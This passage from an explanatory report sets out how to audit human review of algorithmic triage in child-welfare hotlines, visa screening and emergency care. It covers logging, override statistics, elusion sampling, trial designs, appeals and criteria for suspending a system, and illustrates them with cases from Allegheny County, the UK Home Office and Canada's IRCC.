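*Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) reports that the county's work on the tool included an ethical analysis by the researchers Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill before the launch. When 35 parents, lawyers, social workers and others in discussion groups worried that such tools perpetuate racism, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services pointed out that nobody had shown them the evidence on narrower racial gaps in screening. But that evidence would not rule out a biased score, since staff could narrow the gap while working from one. A better check would use outcomes that the agency doesn't control, such as the hospital injuries in the Colorado trial, though even those depend partly on which families take a child to hospital.

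### The UK's visa-streaming tool

In the UK, a score, a routing rule and officers' judgment may all have disadvantaged the same visa applicants. The Home Office used a streaming tool that rated applications red, amber or green, partly by nationality. Officials made the final decisions, but red applications got more scrutiny. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a campaign group, challenged the tool in court with help from Foxglove, a legal non-profit. They argued that the tool discriminated by nationality, and that past refusals made a nationality look riskier, which led to more refusals.

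The Home Office withdrew the tool in August 2020, before any court had ruled on it, and promised to redesign the process. It didn't accept the allegations, so the case doesn't establish how much harm the tool did. But the case illustrates why checking only the reviewers is not enough. Even if officers had treated every red application alike, applicants of some nationalities would still have fared worse because the tool rated more of them red. Seeing the colour could also have influenced the officers' own judgment. Canada's visa triage withholds the system's analysis from officers to guard against this.

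### Gaps in emergency triage by people

Unequal treatment also occurs without automated triage. *Fairness in Healthcare Processes* (Andreswari, Fahrenkrog-Petersen and Mendling, 2026) analysed 413,893 emergency visits to a Boston hospital where staff triaged patients with the Emergency Severity Index, without AI. It compared patients at the same urgency level on the length of their visit, repeated steps, departures from the usual sequence of care, and where they went afterwards, such as home or a hospital ward.

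Race and gender had little connection with any of these outcomes. Insurance and language had a much stronger one, as did age for some outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the link with where patients went at level 3 was 0.49 for language, 0.37 for insurance and 0.21 for age, compared with 0.07 for race and 0.04 for gender. Differences in visit length were mostly negligible, apart from small ones by age among the least urgent patients.

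The figures for insurance and language may be too high. The researchers combined emergency records with the hospital's admissions records and kept patients whose insurance or language was unknown. If the hospital recorded these details mainly when it admitted someone, "unknown" would often just mean that the patient had gone home, and that alone would produce a strong link with where patients went. The data also lacked patients' earlier illnesses, which could explain some of the differences by age and perhaps by insurance.

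A more important limitation for triage is that Andreswari and colleagues compared patients within each urgency level, which assumes the nurse's level was correct. If nurses had rated patients who spoke little English as less urgent than they were, the study would have compared those patients with healthier ones at the same level and missed the error. To find such errors, a hospital would need a later measure of how ill patients were on arrival, such as whether they had emergency surgery within a day. A hospital should check nurses' ratings against that measure before it introduces triage software, because otherwise it won't know which gaps the software created.

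## Auditing the human step

Checking nurses' ratings before the software is installed gives a hospital a baseline. The hospital has to keep checking to find out whether people still correct the system a year later, because models, staff and the mix of cases all change. The procedure here has five steps, and the hospital needs to budget staff time for them before launch.

### Step 1: Record every case

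An auditor can reconstruct a decision only from what the service saved at the time. The researchers who studied Allegheny County's faulty scores had to recalculate the correct ones after some of the records had changed, which left some doubt about their results. A service can avoid this by storing a copy of what the reviewer had on her screen. The record of one contact under the invented service's gate specification might look like this.

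| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| What the system showed | Nothing at first, then "about 18 in 100 contacts in this band are urgent" |
| Version | Model 4, with the cut-offs of 1 March |
| What the reviewer knew | The message and two earlier contacts, then the mother's account by phone |
| First answer | Close |
| Final decision | Escalate |
| Reason | "Baby has not fed since last night" |
| Time taken | 11 minutes |
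| Later outcome | Visit the same evening, urgent |

The order of events matters in this example. The reviewer planned to close the contact, saw the warning, rang the mother and changed her mind. A log that recorded only the final decision would show this as simple agreement with a high score.

The model version matters because developers may replace a model several times a year. Das and colleagues report that reviewers from Canada's National Research Council endorsed retraining the visa triage model every three months. An override rate for a whole year would then average over about four models and could hide a bad one. Contacts that nobody reads also need a record, since the service will later have to draw a random sample from them. That record should include the score, the version and the rule that closed the contact.

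Canada's impact assessment is a fairly good checklist for the technical half of the record. For its work permit tools, IRCC confirms that it logs every recommendation, the exact version behind each decision, the authorised decision-maker, every override and every change to the system. But none of the questions on procedural fairness covers how long an officer spent on an application or what she read, so a department could answer yes to all of them and still not know whether the officer reviewed the application carefully or just clicked through it.

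In its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, advises organisations to record how the person reviewed a contested decision. The service should record acceptances in as much detail as overrides, so that agreeing with the system takes no less work than overriding it.

### Step 2: Read several measures together

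Careful and careless reviewers can have the same override rate, so an auditor should separate overrides by direction and compare their outcomes. Suppose the invented service's staff read every contact in the high and middle bands. The system recommends escalating the high band and closing the middle band, and reviewers misjudge one in ten contacts of each kind.

| System's recommendation | Reviewer's decision | Contacts a month | Urgent |
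|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate | Escalate | 244 | 162 (66%) |
| Escalate | Close (override) | 756 | 18 (2.4%) |
| Close | Escalate (override) | 372 | 81 (22%) |
| Close | Close | 2,628 | 9 (0.3%) |

Reviewers override 28% of recommendations overall, but 76% of recommendations to escalate and only 12% of recommendations to close. The outcomes show that they choose well in both directions. When the system recommends closing, 22% of the contacts that reviewers escalate are urgent, compared with 0.3% of those they close. If they had chosen overrides at random, both figures would be about 3%.

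Visits reveal the outcomes of the 616 escalated contacts, but the 3,384 closed ones need another measure. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, counted a closure in Allegheny County as accurate if nobody reported the child again within 60 days. This takes little work because the county already has the data. But it also counts a closure as accurate when a child is in danger and nobody is around to notice. Ringing back a random sample of closed contacts takes more work but can find some of these cases.

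Comparing individual reviewers takes more data than most services have. Suppose ten reviewers each read 400 randomly assigned contacts a month, including 27 urgent ones, and every reviewer has a 90% chance of recognising each urgent one. In more than a third of months, at least one reviewer would still miss six or more by chance, over twice the average of 2.7, and a manager could wrongly reprimand her for poor performance.

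Escalation rates are steadier. Each of the ten would escalate about 62 contacts, and would very rarely fall below 40 or exceed 83 by chance. A reviewer who escalates 100 is probably applying a different standard, though one can't tell from her rate whether it is a better one. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince compared 11 Allegheny screeners before and after the tool's launch and found no significant change in how consistent they were with one another. They warn that the numbers were probably too small to detect a change, especially within age or racial groups.

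Review times are more informative when managers split them by outcome. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes hiring processes in which a manager considers one candidate's score, profile and responses, while another candidate is rejected with a single click because of a low score. The average time per candidate would hide this difference. At a hotline, the equivalent would be long reviews before escalations and very short ones before closures.

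Data Protection Report, a legal blog, describes earlier ICO advice that monitoring should flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system and can't demonstrate that they have assessed its output. Both conditions matter, because a good reviewer working with an accurate system will also agree with it most of the time. Planted test cases can help show whether a reviewer is assessing the output.

The auditor should then repeat the whole table for each group of callers, because reviewers' overrides may be well chosen for callers who speak the service's main language but close to random for those who use an interpreter.

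### Step 3: Sample the contacts nobody read

None of these measures covers the 6,000 contacts in the low band. Lawyers have a similar problem in large lawsuits, where software discards many documents before anyone reads them. *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, from ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, describes the elusion test they use. Reviewers read a random sample of the discarded documents and use the share that is relevant to estimate the share in the whole pile.

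A triage service should draw its sample every day, because finding an emergency three weeks late improves the statistics but doesn't help the caller. It can mix the sampled contacts into the middle-band queue so that reviewers can't identify them and don't assume they are harmless.

Call the share of unread contacts that are urgent the miss rate, *p*. If each draw is independent, the chance that a sample of *n* contacts includes no urgent ones is

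(1 − *p*)ⁿ

For a 95% chance of finding at least one miss, *n* must be at least ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*). The invented service's miss rate is 0.5%. The last column of the table gives the highest miss rate that the service can't rule out with 95% confidence if it finds no misses.

| Contacts sampled | Staff hours | Chance of finding nothing | Highest miss rate if nothing is found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 61% | 2.95%, or 177 contacts a month |
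| 300 | 30 | 22% | 0.99%, or 60 contacts a month |
| 598 | 60 | 5% | 0.50%, or 30 contacts a month |

A manager who checks 300 contacts from the low band and finds none that are urgent can conclude that the miss rate is probably below 1%, because at any higher rate a sample of 300 would include an urgent contact more than 95% of the time. The band could still contain 60 urgent contacts a month, twice the actual number, and she would have to read every contact to show that there are none. With the actual number, 30, a sample of this size would include no urgent contacts 22% of the time.

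The calculation assumes that the checkers recognise every urgent contact they read. If they recognise 90%, the service needs 665 checks instead of 598, and if they recognise 60%, it needs 998. The calculation also treats the draws as independent, which slightly overstates the number of checks needed. The service would not draw the same contact twice, so about 570 checks from 6,000 contacts would be enough, instead of 598.

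A sample of 598 contacts is more useful for detecting misses than for estimating how common they are. If three of the contacts are urgent, the best estimate of the urgent share is 0.5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 1.5%, or from 6 to almost 90 contacts a month.

The sample would also take 60 of the 400 staff hours. In that time, reviewers could check about 600 middle-band contacts, of which 18 would be urgent on average, compared with about three in the sample. It therefore makes sense to draw the full sample at launch and after each major change, and to check 100 contacts a month in between. Six months of these checks add up to 600 contacts, but managers can combine them only if the model has stayed the same. If the model changed every three months, the monthly samples would never reach 598 contacts for any one version.

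Checking each group separately takes more work. If next month's low band holds 4,800 contacts from group A and 1,200 from group B, again with 16 and 14 urgent ones, the same assurance requires 898 checks for A and 256 for B, or about 115 hours. Group A needs more checks because its miss rate is lower. A single sample of 598 from the whole band would include only about 120 contacts from B, with a 24% chance that none of them were urgent. The service could reduce the work by choosing one miss rate to rule out for both groups. At 1.17%, B's actual rate, this takes 256 checks per group, or about 51 hours in total.

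Sampling only the unread contacts leaves out the mistakes that reviewers make. ACEDS cautions that a sample of discarded documents alone can overestimate how much of the relevant material a search has found. At the invented service, reviewers escalate 243 urgent contacts, and a perfect sample of the low band would indicate 30 misses. The service would then appear to find 89% of urgent contacts, but the true figure is 81% because reviewers also read and close 27 urgent contacts.

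Lawyers can avoid this by sampling both kinds of rejected document. The law firm Sidley summarises a patent dispute over a neck-worn fan in which an order required the plaintiff to do elusion testing. In the procedure Sidley describes, the sample is drawn from documents that matched no search term and documents that people read and rejected. A triage service should do the same. High-band closures are a good place to start. Of the 756, 18 are wrong, so checking 125 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

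Random checks also can't replace human involvement where the law requires it, because they leave some decisions unchecked. According to *Automated decision making*, the law firm Burges Salmon's summary of the ICO's draft, a person must assess every case for the decision to count as meaningfully human.

### Step 4: Test whether the whole arrangement helps

Human review may not make people safer than a different arrangement would, even when reviewers choose their overrides well. To find out, a service has to compare outcomes with and without the review. The available study designs differ in what they can show and whom they put at risk.

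| Design | What it can show | Main weakness | Ethical cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel running | How often staff and the system disagree | Nobody acts on the output, so the human step goes untested | The system may give a correct warning that nobody reads |
| Staggered introduction | How decisions and outcomes change as each office starts | A few offices may differ for other reasons | Some offices wait for a benefit, and others meet the first faults |
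| Randomised access | The effect on outcomes at every level of risk | It needs many cases and outcomes for everyone | Some people go without a tool that might protect them |
| Comparison at a cut-off | The effect on cases close to the line | It reveals nothing about other cases | Very little, if the cut-off already exists |

Parallel running carries a risk because the software may give a high score to a contact that staff are about to close. Managers should decide before the run starts who will review such contacts. A supervisor could read the ten highest-scoring closures each day. This interferes slightly with the comparison, but it would be hard to explain to a family why nobody had looked.

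In a staggered introduction, four offices might start three months apart, in random order. Researchers can then compare each office with its own past and with the offices still waiting, so a bad winter is less likely to mislead them. If the first office has serious problems, the others don't have to start. But with only four offices, one new manager could distort the result.

Randomising access to an algorithm's scores gives the clearest evidence of their effect. Grimon and Mills note that early studies of algorithmic support could measure effects only at cut-offs, whereas their trial in Colorado covered children at all levels of risk. Withholding the scores was defensible because nobody knew whether they helped, and the teams still assessed every family in the usual way. It is harder to defend now that the trial has found fewer injuries among children whose teams had scores. A trial that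 withheld human review would be harder still to justify, because it would remove a protection people already had.

Some randomisation is easier to defend when staff can't read every contact. The invented service can't read the 600 lowest-scoring contacts in its middle band. It could take the lowest 1,200, choose 600 of them by lottery and read those. Staff would do the same work, and researchers could compare the two halves, provided they learned the outcomes of the unread half from later calls or hospital records. But some contacts would lose their place to others with slightly lower scores.

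Trials need many cases because urgent ones are rare. Suppose a new arrangement reduced the share of urgent contacts the service misses from 19% to 14%. A trial that split contacts evenly would need about 1,720 urgent ones for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the 5% level. Collecting that many would take nearly six months, even if researchers knew which closed contacts had been urgent.

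The gate specification locks each reviewer's first answer before the warning appears, which makes one part of the arrangement easier to test. If reviewers change 60 planned closures after seeing the warning, and visits show that six of those contacts were urgent, the warning has led to six urgent visits and 54 needless ones. The test withholds nothing from anyone. Its weakness is that reviewers may put less thought into a first answer when they know a warning will follow.

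A cut-off comparison works only if staff can't move cases across the line. If nurses record pain as severe to get patients seen sooner, the patients just above the line will differ from those just below it. The outcome data must also cover both sides equally. If staff examine only the contacts above the line, they will find more emergencies there whether or not the review helps.

Many agencies have only figures from before and after a tool's launch. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince compared about 31,000 Allegheny County children reported before the tool's launch with about 34,000 reported afterwards. Investigations more often led to further action or a new report, though some of this improvement faded. Closures may have become slightly less accurate, mostly for children aged four to six. But the county had also stopped requiring a home assessment for that age group, so the tool may not have been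 the cause.

A second evaluation dealt with this problem better by using a comparison group. Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, a 2023 summary of the second phase, reports that the share of investigated children who later received services fell by 20% after the tool's launch. Most of this fall probably had another cause, because the share also fell by 18.4% for reports that the law requires the county to investigate, which the tool could not affect. Without this comparison, the fall could have suggested that the tool was sending investigators to the wrong families.

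The county is less convincing on removals from home. Removals fell significantly among the investigations the tool could affect, while they fell less, and not significantly, in the comparison group. The county takes this as a sign the tool may have helped. But one significant result and one non-significant result don't establish that the two changes differ, and evaluators would have to test the difference itself. The period after the launch, October 2019 to March 2021, also included the start of the pandemic.

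### Step 5: Use appeals and complaints

Appeals are useful for finding wrongful refusals because the person refused knows about the decision, has a reason to object and may have evidence the service lacked. The ICO's draft guidance says if reviewers regularly change decisions when people challenge them, the system may have a problem. It also gives organisations up to a month to respond, with two more months for complex cases. That wait may be acceptable for a loan but not for an urgent call.

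People who appeal are not a random sample, so the reversal rate on appeal is not the error rate for all decisions. Few appeals can mean that people have given up or never understood the decision. Michigan's unemployment agency eventually reversed 70% of the fraud penalties that nobody had appealed.

Some people who doubt a decision ask each other about it instead of asking the agency. Das and colleagues quote a Reddit post about a traveller with a four-hour layover in Canada. An officer had refused him a transit visa, partly for insufficient funds, although he had reported C$1,500 for the stay. The poster asked whether this was too little, but didn't accuse the department of a mistake. An auditor who counted only formal challenges would miss cases like this.

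Wrongful closures seldom lead to complaints. Grimon and Mills point out that families often never learn that someone reported them if the county closes the report and offers no services. A parent who does find out may be relieved, and the child can't complain. A teacher who made the report could object, but only if the hotline tells her the outcome.

Later reports are a better source of evidence about mistaken closures. Using California data from 2014 to 2019, Grimon and Mills calculate that most children with a first confirmed finding of maltreatment had been the subject of an earlier report that nobody investigated. Some of those closures were surely right at the time, because a child who is safe in March can be in danger by October. Still, whenever staff confirm an urgent case, they should look for earlier contacts about the same person and reread any that the service closed. This review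 can't find people who never come to the service's attention again, so it doesn't replace the random sample.

### Who gets to see the records

Allegheny has been unusually open. It hired the Stanford researchers for both evaluations, gave them de-identified records and published their analyses. But it also wrote a summary that describes a "striking alignment" between three studies that found smaller racial gaps. The Stanford study reported that the gap fell by 32% for investigations, 92% for cases opened and 100% for removals, but only the reduction for cases opened was statistically significant. The agency's summary is therefore best read alongside the underlying analysis.

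Canada requires outside peer review of federal automated decision systems at impact level II or above, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. The published review of its visa triage dates from 2018, before the Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect, and IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2026) page acknowledges that the review doesn't cover everything in the Directive. Das and colleagues add that the reviewers mainly evaluated the modelling rather than officers' decisions. IRCC has override logs and bias tests, but much of this is not public.

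IRCC doesn't say what share of automatic eligibility approvals it sends for full human review, or whether it selects them at random, so outsiders can't tell what it would mean if the reviews found no problems.

Canadian departments fill in the impact assessment themselves. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* tells them to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, since an unknown safeguard earns no points, but for questions about risk, a department can lower its score by not knowing how dangerous the system is.

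Access to commercial software depends on the contract. The 2023 text of the Government of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2019) requires the government to keep the right to test proprietary systems and to let outside parties audit them. Any service that buys triage software should insist on the same right. Outside auditors also need to draw their own random sample, including from the unread contacts, and to publish what they find. In Spain, the organisation that audited VioGén had no access to its code or data, so it could not draw such a sample.

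### When to suspend the system

Managers should set limits before the launch, when they have no bad result to explain away. The ICO's warning about frequent reversals comes without a number, so each service has to choose its own. The invented service could suspend a function after any of these findings:

1. A sample of 598 unread contacts includes seven or more urgent ones. At the expected miss rate of 0.5%, this would happen by chance about 3% of the time. If the rate had tripled, the sample would reach the limit about four times in five.
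2. Staff confirm a mistake that the software will repeat for every similar contact, such as Noora Health's rule on severe hypertension. One case is enough.
3. The miss rate for one group is above the limit that the service set for everyone, even if the overall rate is acceptable.
4. Reviewers escalate planted urgent contacts mainly when the score is high, or close files faster than anyone could read them.
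5. Contacts that reviewers escalate against the system's advice are urgent no more often than those they agree to close.
6. The service can't establish which version scored a contact or what the reviewer saw.

The choice of what to suspend depends on what would replace it. If the invented service switched off its scores and staff read 4,000 contacts at random, they would see about 120 of the 300 urgent ones instead of 270. After a bad sample, it would usually be safer to return to the previous version, or to stop automatic closures only for the kind of contact where the sample revealed a problem. For the second finding, the service should stop those closures the same day and have people read the affected contacts, including ones it has already closed.

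If the fourth or fifth finding shows that review has failed, the service can no longer count it as a safeguard. It should bring in other staff to recheck recent closures while it finds out whether time, training or the screen caused the failure. A system that refuses benefits or accuses people is easier to suspend. Michigan's agency could have switched off its automatic fraud findings much earlier than it did without leaving anyone in danger.

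Someone on every shift needs the authority to suspend a function without asking the people who bought or built the system. The service should switch the function back on only after the corrected version has scored a new sample of 598 and the result stays below the limit.
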